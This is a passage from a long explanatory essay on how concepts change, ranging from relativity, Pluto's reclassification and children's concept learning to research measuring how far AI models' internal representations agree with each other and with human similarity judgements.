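m²c² = E²/c² − p²

where c is the speed of light. Some textbooks say that mass increases with speed, but Einstein himself advised against this in a letter of 1948 and preferred to speak only of the mass a body has at rest.

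Rivadulla's reply works against the claim that relativistic mass depends on who measures it, but not so well against Kuhn's point about energy. An object's rest mass doesn't always equal the sum of the rest masses of its parts. A helium nucleus, for example, has about 0.8% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately. Newton's concept of mass was both additive and the same for every observer, and the modern concept kept only the second feature. *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018) argues that focusing on mass is bound to leave the dispute unsettled.

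It is easier to show that the old predictions survived. In relativity, a body's momentum is

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

and at low speeds this is very nearly Newton's *mv*. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. Physicists therefore call Newton's mechanics a limiting case of relativity. Engineers can keep using the old concepts, and the new theory also tells them when to stop.

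Some new theories don't contain the old one so neatly. *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of light. The older theory treats light as rays and predicts infinite brightness wherever the rays focus, as they do in a rainbow. The more accurate wave theory corrects this, but according to the entry, a full explanation of the rainbow still needs rays. If so, even someone with a better theory may have reasons to keep an older concept.

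Physicists of 1905 could follow Einstein's argument because he built it from familiar things such as clocks, measuring rods and trains. Many took years to accept it. Physics students now learn both Newtonian and relativistic mechanics, usually Newtonian first, and use whichever suits the problem.

### What counts as a planet

Astronomers changed what counts as a planet by a vote. In 2005, a team led by Mike Brown discovered Eris, an icy body far beyond Neptune that is slightly narrower than Pluto but about 25% more massive (National Geographic, *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago*, 2026). This made it hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

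The International Astronomical Union adopted a definition in August 2006. According to its press release, IAU (2006), a planet in the Solar System must:

- orbit the Sun
- have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape
- have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third test because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. Pluto, Eris and the largest asteroid, Ceres, became "dwarf planets". Dwarf planets do not count as planets under the definition, so eight planets remained.

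Astronomers could easily have defined "planet" differently. According to Schilling, in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, a draft published eight days before the official definition would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Ceres, Eris and Pluto's moon Charon. The planetary scientist Alan Stern would count any body that is round under its own gravity and too small to be a star, which would give the Solar System over 100 planets, including our Moon. *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Stern objects to the official definition because the Earth would not qualify if it were in the outer Solar System, where a body needs more mass to clear its orbit. Brown defends the present definition and warns that poor classifications lead scientists to ask the wrong questions.

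Both sides have a point, as Dupré's cook and botanist did. Someone who studies how bodies affect each other's orbits has reason to care whether a body dominates its region, while Stern's definition is more useful for studying mountains and glaciers. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) argues that astronomers counted moons as planets from the Copernican Revolution until the 1920s, and that the public developed the narrower concept separately. The paper is partly advocacy, since Stern co-wrote it.

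New observations raised the question, but a naming rule made it urgent. The union had one procedure for naming small bodies and different conventions for planets, so it could not name Eris until it had decided which of the two Eris was. Metzger and colleagues think it should have changed the naming procedure instead of the classification. An AI system whose instructions depend on a category could face a similar problem when it encounters a case that nobody foresaw.

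The new definition is easy to learn, but agreeing on it has been much harder. Over 300 scientists signed a petition against it within five days. The union did not count the votes on the definition itself, though 411 members voted on the accompanying resolution about Pluto. Metzger and colleagues cite an argument that the vagueness of "planet" had been useful because it let different kinds of astronomers discuss their work without settling what the word meant. In 2026, the head of NASA told Congress that he wanted Pluto reinstated, partly so that Clyde Tombaugh, who discovered it, would get the credit he deserved.

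The classification of whales is an older example. In 1818, a New York inspector sued a merchant who had not paid the fish oil inspection fee on his barrels of whale oil. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury sided with the inspector. The legislature later changed the law to exclude whale oil. The better classification of whales didn't settle whether their oil needed inspecting, so people had to consider the purpose of the law.

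### How people learn a concept they cannot yet express

Children's concepts go through changes that resemble the separation of heat from temperature. Carey and her colleagues found that many young children say a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. These children have not yet separated weight from density, or from how heavy a thing feels. Seeing more examples of heavy and light things is not enough to correct this, because the children need two concepts to describe the examples properly.

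In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey explains how someone can learn a concept they could not express before. Her best-known example is counting. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" with little idea of what the words mean. Over the next year or more, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually the child realizes that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before, which gives the rest of the list meaning. The memorized words served as placeholders. Carey thinks that scientists also begin with partly understood symbols and give them meaning through analogies and models.

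The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that learning a concept means guessing what it is and testing the guess, and people can't make a guess they can't express. In that case, they could only combine concepts they already had. Carey replies that learners don't need to be able to express a new concept in advance, because the placeholders get part of their meaning from their relations to one another. If Fodor is right, there may be a fixed limit to what people can learn from an AI system, but on Carey's account good notation and teaching could extend it. A label like "gloobish" conveys little by itself, but it might be a useful start if it came with other labels and rules connecting them.

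In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard ranks conceptual changes by how much of a classification they disturb. Adding a new example of a known kind is a small change. Copernicus made a larger one when he moved the Earth into the same category as Mars. Darwin made a still larger one when he based biological classification on common descent instead of resemblance.

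Thagard also wrote a computer program that compares rival theories by how well their claims and the evidence fit together. Given the dispute over burning, it accepted Lavoisier's claims and rejected phlogiston. The evidence came from Lavoisier's own account, so the test was hardly neutral. Still, the result suggests that someone could have good reasons to switch theories, even though the two classified substances differently.

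Teaching can shorten the process. In *Is heat hot?*, Wiser and Amin (2001) had success with adolescents when the teaching integrated the everyday view of heat with the scientific one. Young adolescents found it difficult to treat the two as equally valid alternatives. Kuhn's advice to keep two vocabularies apart may therefore suit historians better than beginners.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

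Suppose people in 1770 had trained an AI system by rewarding it for classifying substances as the leading chemists did. It would have learned that metals are compounds, and any step towards Lavoisier's system would have lowered its score. A system that had to share the concept of time physicists held in 1900 could not have proposed relativity. Developers could update such a system whenever people changed their minds, but people would still have to make every conceptual discovery themselves.

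Requiring new concepts to be translatable would not have prevented these advances. Lavoisier could explain oxygen to people who believed in phlogiston, and Einstein could explain simultaneity to people who had learned Newton's physics. But the requirement might have delayed the advances, especially if it had meant convincing sceptics like Priestley as well as informing them.

Hu wants a definition of "concept" that allows for revision. His proposal assigns each new piece of experience to whichever rival concept gives the shortest description of it. Boundaries then move, and concepts split or merge, as the morning star and the evening star merged into Venus. No program can calculate the shortest possible description in every case, so a real system would have to approximate it.

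People learned every new concept in these four cases, which is encouraging but not surprising, because the history of science contains only revisions that people made and understood. If some better way of classifying substances had been too complicated for anyone to learn, no chemist would have proposed it and no historian could have written about it. Concluding from this history that people can learn any better concept would be similar to a mistake the physicist Arthur Eddington described, in which someone whose net has two-inch holes concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches.

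The successful revisions also came from people who had to work their way from the old concepts to the new ones, so there was already a route that a person could follow and teachers could improve. An AI system might reach a concept through millions of small adjustments in training, none of which would mean anything to a student.

Quantum mechanics perhaps comes closest to an exception. Physicists have used it to make extremely accurate predictions for about a century, but they still disagree about what its central concept, the wave function, describes. People can evidently learn to use a concept well without agreeing on what it means. Even so, people invented quantum mechanics, whereas the mathematics that AI systems discovered in 2026 could exist before anyone understood it.

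## Measurements of agreement between AI models

Unlike the history of science, neural networks can provide evidence about concepts that no human has learned, because researchers can compare two networks' representations without knowing what either represents. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks trained separately should encode the same inputs in similar ways, a tendency called representational convergence. Researchers have found a good deal of evidence for it but disagree about how far it goes and what causes it.

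### Two ways to compare networks

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Comparing the networks number by number doesn't work because their layers may have different sizes, and even if the sizes match, the tenth number in one network may not track the same property as the tenth in the other.

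One common measure, **mutual nearest neighbours**, depends only on which inputs are close together in each network. For each input, researchers list the *k* other inputs whose representations are closest to its own, making one list per network. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs.

As an invented example, suppose two networks each place five animals along a line, and *k* is 2. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

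| Animal | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 4 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 6 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 7 | dog, wolf | dog, goldfish | 1 of 2 |
| Goldfish | 8 | 9 | shark, cat | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Shark | 10 | 0 | goldfish, cat | wolf, dog | 0 of 2 |

Network A separates mammals from fish, while network B orders animals from dangerous to harmless. They share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *k* is the number of neighbours counted for each input and *n* is the number of inputs. Here that average is 2/4, or 0.5, so 0.6 is only slightly higher. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours each, the average would be about 0.01.

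**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, is stricter because it uses the whole arrangement, including how far apart unrelated things are. Researchers first subtract each network's average representation from all its representations. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, they then multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. This gives Kᵢⱼ for one network and Lᵢⱼ for the other, which are large when the two inputs differ from the average in the same direction. The score is

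CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all pairs. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match exactly, apart from rotation and overall size.

The CKA of the two animal networks is only 0.07, but it would be 0.89 without the shark. A single item that the two networks place very differently can almost eliminate global agreement, even when most neighbours still match. Much of the dispute about convergence comes from this difference between CKA and measures of neighbour agreement.

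### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and models that learn from either one might infer the same underlying world.

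"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks represented the photographs more similarly to one another, while weaker models varied more. This may be partly because the 78 included dozens of small networks trained on different datasets, some of them made of synthetic images.

More surprisingly, models trained on different kinds of data also agreed to some extent. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they compared which ten other items each model placed nearest to it. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, which is far above chance but far below 1, the score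 for identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of agreement between models. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on many tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Second, if there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to find it than smaller ones. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, which could keep even a very large model from finding a complicated one of its own.

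A mathematical argument supports the idea in a simplified world. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. In the ideal case, its similarity for two observations *a* and *b* becomes

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + a constant

The fraction compares how often *a* and *b* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then pictures occur together as often as the matching sentences do. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences would then learn the same similarities.

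Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues ask how words could fully describe a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could express a belief in free speech. They accept that models can't converge completely when their data contain different information. Like the theorem about natural latents, the argument guarantees agreement only under conditions that real data may not meet.

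### Does size explain the trend?

Larger networks can score higher on measures of agreement for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two such reasons. First, CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks provide more comparisons, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

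To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each went with a random picture, found the highest score again, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time. A real score *s* then became

corrected score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* was below the threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same number of Wikipedia pictures as the original study. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis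 that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

But the correction can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the larger model seems to agree less. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that this can explain the missing CKA trend. The layers whose activity varies in the most directions score highest by chance, so they largely set the threshold, even if the real agreement is in other layers.

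In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction reversed the trend with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction after correction when Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance. Measuring agreement by mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids the problem, because every pair of layers then has the same chance score. Gröger and colleagues' method is a sound way to test whether two models agree more than chance would predict, but it is less reliable for comparing how much models of different sizes agree. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally.

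### How detailed is the agreement?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured agreement depends on the test inputs as well as the models. With only about a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may just be the other vehicles in the set. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

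In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between vision and language models on increasingly large sets of pictures and captions. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so models could still agree at that scale. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew.

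They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in agreement comes at least partly from keeping the number of neighbours at ten as the set grows, which tests agreement over shorter distances. This is compatible with the first conclusion, since agreement only over longer distances is coarse.

Better descriptions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't continue the original trend towards closer agreement with vision models, but they partly did on two tests of predicting text and everyday situations. The comparison used the same vision models throughout,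 so improving both kinds of model might give a different result.

Two networks can also agree across the whole set of inputs without agreeing on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. In the animal example, each network's tree has four links, and the two trees share three of them: wolf–dog, dog–cat and cat–goldfish. But cat and goldfish are 5 apart in network A and 2 apart in network B.

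You and colleagues found that more capable vision and language models shared more of these links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. The trend weakened when they required the links to have similar lengths. They conclude that models converge much more on which things are related, both locally and globally, than on the distances between them. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore adds some evidence of global agreement, but much less than its overall score suggests.

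### When agreement comes without understanding

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that 14 language models were less alike after training than before it. They compared the models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Average CKA fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. If similarity came mainly from learning about the world, the trained models should have been more alike than the untrained ones.

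The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, but they shared a general design and processed the same text, so they may have responded similarly to simple properties of the problems, such as length. A high score therefore can't by itself show that two models have learned the same concepts. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because Usama and Chang report CKA of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models elsewhere in the paper and don't explain the difference.

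Usama and Chang's trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas other subjects allow several good approaches. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it needs a separate test.

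The models were most alike while processing a problem and much less alike while producing an answer. Their similarity, measured by CKA, fell from 0.875 in the layers before a model's correctness became detectable to 0.274 in the layers after. Two systems may therefore encode a situation similarly and still reason about it differently. This matters for safety because comparing how two models represent a request may not reveal what they will do with it.

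### The problem of shared human data

The models in most of these studies learned from things people made. People photograph what interests them, write about it using their own categories, and label pictures with their own words. A vision model and a language model could therefore agree because both learned how people divide the world, rather than because the world has only one good set of categories.

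Quanta Magazine explains why researchers try to vary the training data. If several models learn from the same data, the stronger ones may agree because they are better at picking up its quirks. Agreement between models that learned from different datasets is better evidence, and agreement across pictures and text is better still. But pictures and text from the internet both come from human activity. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories would be expected from overlapping internet data.

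Some direct evidence supports this explanation. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models using a measure that can give different results in each direction between two models. It finds that models of other kinds of data converge towards language models, and suggests that they are approaching the structure that language imposes on experience. This interpretation isn't proven. Each model learned from only one kind of data, which reduces the chance that text directly influenced the others, but people's choices about which pictures to take and share may still have shaped what the image models learned.

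*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined four language models. Words on related topics clustered together reliably in three of them, but disguised synonyms did so in only one. This pattern is better explained by models learning which words tend to occur together than by models all converging on the same meanings, though four models are too few to settle the question.

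Huh and colleagues acknowledge a further bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, and favour designs that run well on existing computer chips. Models might therefore become more alike because their developers make similar choices, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

If AI models agree because they learn from human data, then models that learn from text will tend to have human categories, but systems that learn from sensors, simulations or their own experiments may not. If models agree because they learn about the same world, those systems should converge too. To test which explanation is right, researchers need models that learned from data with as little human influence as possible.

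### Molecules, galaxies and artificial languages

The best evidence of agreement between models comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials and proteins. Some took a molecule as a string of symbols, and others took the positions of its atoms in space. These two kinds of model had more similar representations than language and vision models had in earlier work. Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model.

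Human photographs or captions can't easily explain this agreement. But the models started with human concepts, because their inputs already divided matter into atoms, and many learned to predict the same physical quantities. The result shows that different models can converge after people have chosen the basic units and the task, but not that they would discover those units themselves. Goodman's "grue" raises the same difficulty, because what we infer from evidence depends on the concepts we start with.

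The study also found that training data affected the representations more than a model's design did. When models trained mainly on materials were given unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. By global measures, they agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials. As with the language problems, high agreement sometimes meant that the models had missed the same details.

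Astronomy offers another test because physicists can already combine observations from different telescopes into one account of a galaxy. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) uses that account as an outside standard for judging what models have learned. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 models' representations of the same galaxies observed by different telescopes. Some comparisons use two sets of images, and others pair images with spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength.

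All 139 comparisons showed more agreement between neighbours than chance would produce, although larger models didn't agree more. The researchers then tried to predict each galaxy's redshift, which is how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth. They fitted a simple formula to a model's representations of images from one telescope and applied it to the same model's representations of images from the other. The formulas scored 0.503 on average on images from the telescope they were fitted to, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On images from the other telescope, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

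The models therefore kept similar galaxies together but didn't encode redshift in the same way for both telescopes. Translation might still be possible, because the researchers deliberately made no adjustment for the second telescope, and an extra step that learned the difference might have worked. Many of the models seem to be general image models, so human photographs may have influenced how they grouped galaxies.

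*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses invented languages that share their higher-level grammar but differ in lower-level rules. Because the researchers know exactly what the languages have in common, they can calculate what an ideal learner would represent and compare it with what networks learn. The comparison can show whether shared structure is enough to make networks' representations converge, but it can't show how much of that structure the real world has, because the researchers chose it themselves.

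### Agreeing with each other but not with people

Models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. If a third network placed the five animals exactly where network B does, the two networks would score 1 on every measure here, but someone who sorts animals into mammals and fish would still disagree with both. Dozens of chemistry models could share a way of grouping molecules that no chemist has thought of. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that convergence between models doesn't imply that people can interpret what they converge on.

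Models and people may group things the same way for different reasons. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show what a model represents. Two classifiers that both relied on the snow in wolf pictures could represent nearly the same images as similar, and those groupings could also match a person's.

Agreement between models makes it easier to translate between them. In 2025, researchers found a way to convert one language model's representations of sentences into another's, and Edamadaka and colleagues note that it needed no matched examples. Translation helps when one AI system has to work with another, but it doesn't show people what either system's concepts mean. Agreement also limits how far people can rely on one model to check another, because two models with the same mistaken concept would miss the same error.

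## Comparing models with people and training them to match

AI models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so researchers compare models with people directly, often using tests from psychology. They have also trained models to group things as people do, which is the most direct way to find out how useful it is for models to match people.

### Which is the odd one out?

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which two they find most alike. Researchers can give a model the same test by finding which two pictures have the closest representations in the model and counting the third as the odd one out.

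Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, compare how people and vision models pick the odd one out of three images. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. Given lemons, a telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree.

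THINGS, a widely used collection of these judgements, has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Random guesses would match a person's answer a third of the time. People disagree so often that the best possible predictor would match only about two-thirds of the answers, so 60% is a good score for a model.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a similar test in words to 77 openly available language models. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to arrange 128 objects in a space, then compared that arrangement with one based on human answers. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training, while a model's size made little difference.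 Some of this advantage may come from being better at answering in the required form. The largest model had 42 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

### Broad agreement, different details

Language models seem to match people's broad categories better than the finer structure within them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with data from three psychology studies from the 1970s. In those studies, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, people rated how well items fitted a category. People consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example.

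The first test used a standard clustering program to group each model's representations and compared the resulting groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. If a model's representations reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. But the test mostly used each word's representation at the model's first layer, before context could affect it. A model might still give human-like answers if asked how typical a penguin is, much as GPT-4 gave human-like ratings of colours.

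Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently each set of categories summarizes the items. Their score adds two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits an item's category gives about which item it is. If eight items form two categories of four, knowing an item's category halves the possibilities, which is one bit. With eight categories of one item each, knowing the category gives three bits. D is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category, and β sets how much D counts. Large categories keep I(X; C) low but usually increase D.

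The models' clusters always scored better (lower) than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that look inefficient but may help with flexible reasoning. However, the test favoured the models, because D depends on distances between representations and the clustering program forms groups that keep those distances small. The result shows that human categories aren't the most compact way to divide such a space, but it doesn't explain why people have them. The models' scores also had no clear relation to their results on a broad test of knowledge.

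### Do better models resemble people more closely?

If the world leads capable minds to the same concepts, models should become more like people as they improve. Image classifiers did so for several years. The more accurate they became, the better they predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps monkeys and people recognize objects.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has since reversed. Models that were about 70% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, matched monkey neurons best. They explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less. In a second comparison, a 2023 model that labels photographs better than people matched the neurons no better than a model from 2019.

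Linsley and colleagues also compared which parts of a photograph people and models use to identify an object. People highlighted these parts in an online game. The best-matching network captured about half the variation in the highlights, but the match fell sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds, watermarks and other details that matter less to people.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared more than 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions. As models grew, their match with neural responses levelled off, but their match with behaviour kept improving. Making vision models bigger therefore brings their judgments closer to people's, but perhaps not the internal variables behind those judgments.

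For language, researchers usually record someone's brain activity with an fMRI scanner while they read or listen, and give a model the same text. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies, most of which used this method. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But larger models give the formula more numbers to work with, and in one study the advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers allowed for this. Another study found that 100 million words of training, a realistic amount for a child, was enough for a nearly maximal match.

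*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that the match between language models and brain activity stops improving at about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Models may stop becoming more brain-like as they become more capable, or fMRI may be unable to detect further improvement because it measures blood flow in small regions that each contain many neurons.

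### Useful patterns that people do not see

Image classifiers can learn useful patterns that people don't notice. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a model gives the wrong answer. Many treated these examples as defects until Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

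They started with small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For each photograph, they chose one of the ten kinds at random, altered the picture slightly until a network classified it as that kind, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone.

The new network classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could not have learned this from what people see in the training pictures, because the labels were unrelated to that. It must have learned from the faint patterns the researchers had added, so those patterns must be real regularities that also occur in unaltered photographs and help to classify them.

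Adversarial training can teach a network to ignore such patterns by training it on altered pictures with the correct labels. This usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. In Linsley and colleagues' comparison, the network that best matched people's highlights had been trained this way, which suggests that a network that ignores these patterns relies more on the features people use.

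*MAME* used people's feedback to study which changes to an image they can see. It found that people and a network agreed fairly well on high-level features but differed in low-level processing. Some differences in what people and models detect may therefore come from early visual processing rather than from different concepts of, say, a dog.

### Whose concepts should a model match?

People don't all have the same concepts either. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge the similarity of either ten animals or ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and said which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time.

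A statistical program then grouped people who answered alike, allowing for inconsistency in each person's answers. The researchers estimated how many more groups the population contained with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct versions of their meaning. The chance that two random people shared a version was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

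In a second experiment, participants judged whether each animal or politician had various features, and the results were similar. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

People were largely unaware of these differences. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

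These "versions" are patterns of similarity judgements and features, so different versions of a concept can still cover the same things. Two people may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still recognize all the same penguins. People usually talk about animals without trouble despite such differences, so an AI system probably doesn't need to match anyone's similarity judgements exactly. The differences could matter more for words such as "equity" or "peace", whose meanings people already dispute.

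A developer who trains a model to match "human" concepts has to choose which people to include and how to combine their answers. Most studies use average or majority answers, which may not describe any real person. Developers could instead train models to match individuals. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) adapts a general model of image similarity to each participant's own judgements.

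### Teaching vision models to judge similarity as people do

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether vision models would work better if their similarity judgments were closer to people's. The THINGS collection has millions of human similarity judgments but only a few thousand images. Large models trained on it directly would overfit to those images and lose much of what they had learned.

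The researchers therefore trained a "teacher" first. They took an existing vision model, left it unchanged, and added an adjustable step that turns each representation x into Wx + b, where W is a grid of numbers and b is a list. From the adjusted representations they calculated S, the similarity of each pair of pictures. For pictures 1, 2 and 3, the probability that the teacher judges 1 and 2 most alike is

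exp(S₁₂) / [exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃)]

They chose W and b so that these probabilities matched estimates of how divided people would be. A penalty on large changes to W helped preserve the original model's information about which pictures are close together.

The teacher then judged ten million sets of three pictures, drawn from more than a million ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained several other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgements. They tested the students against new human answers to three kinds of odd-one-out question. The table shows how often models chose the majority's answer, and how often people agreed with each other.

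| Pictures | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The biggest change was in the broad comparisons, where the worst model had done little better than chance. That model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

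The student models could score higher than people because they only had to match the majority. Suppose 80% of people pick the starfish and 20% pick the cat. A model that picks the starfish always agrees with the majority, but two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time. The models' choices had become more typical than most people's, but this doesn't mean the models understood each person better.

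The students' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. For the broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

The training also helped with tasks that didn't involve similarity judgements:

- **Learning from one example.** The students had to recognize new categories after seeing one labelled picture of each. They improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One model's accuracy on breeds of pet rose 2.7-fold.
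- **Unfamiliar members of a category.** All the students did better when the test pictures showed different subgroups from those in training.
- **Misleading photographs.** On natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

A likely reason is that the human judgements supplied information missing from the models' original training. The label "lizard" identifies what a picture shows, but it doesn't include the fact that lizards and dogs are both animals. That information helps a model generalize from one lizard to other animals.

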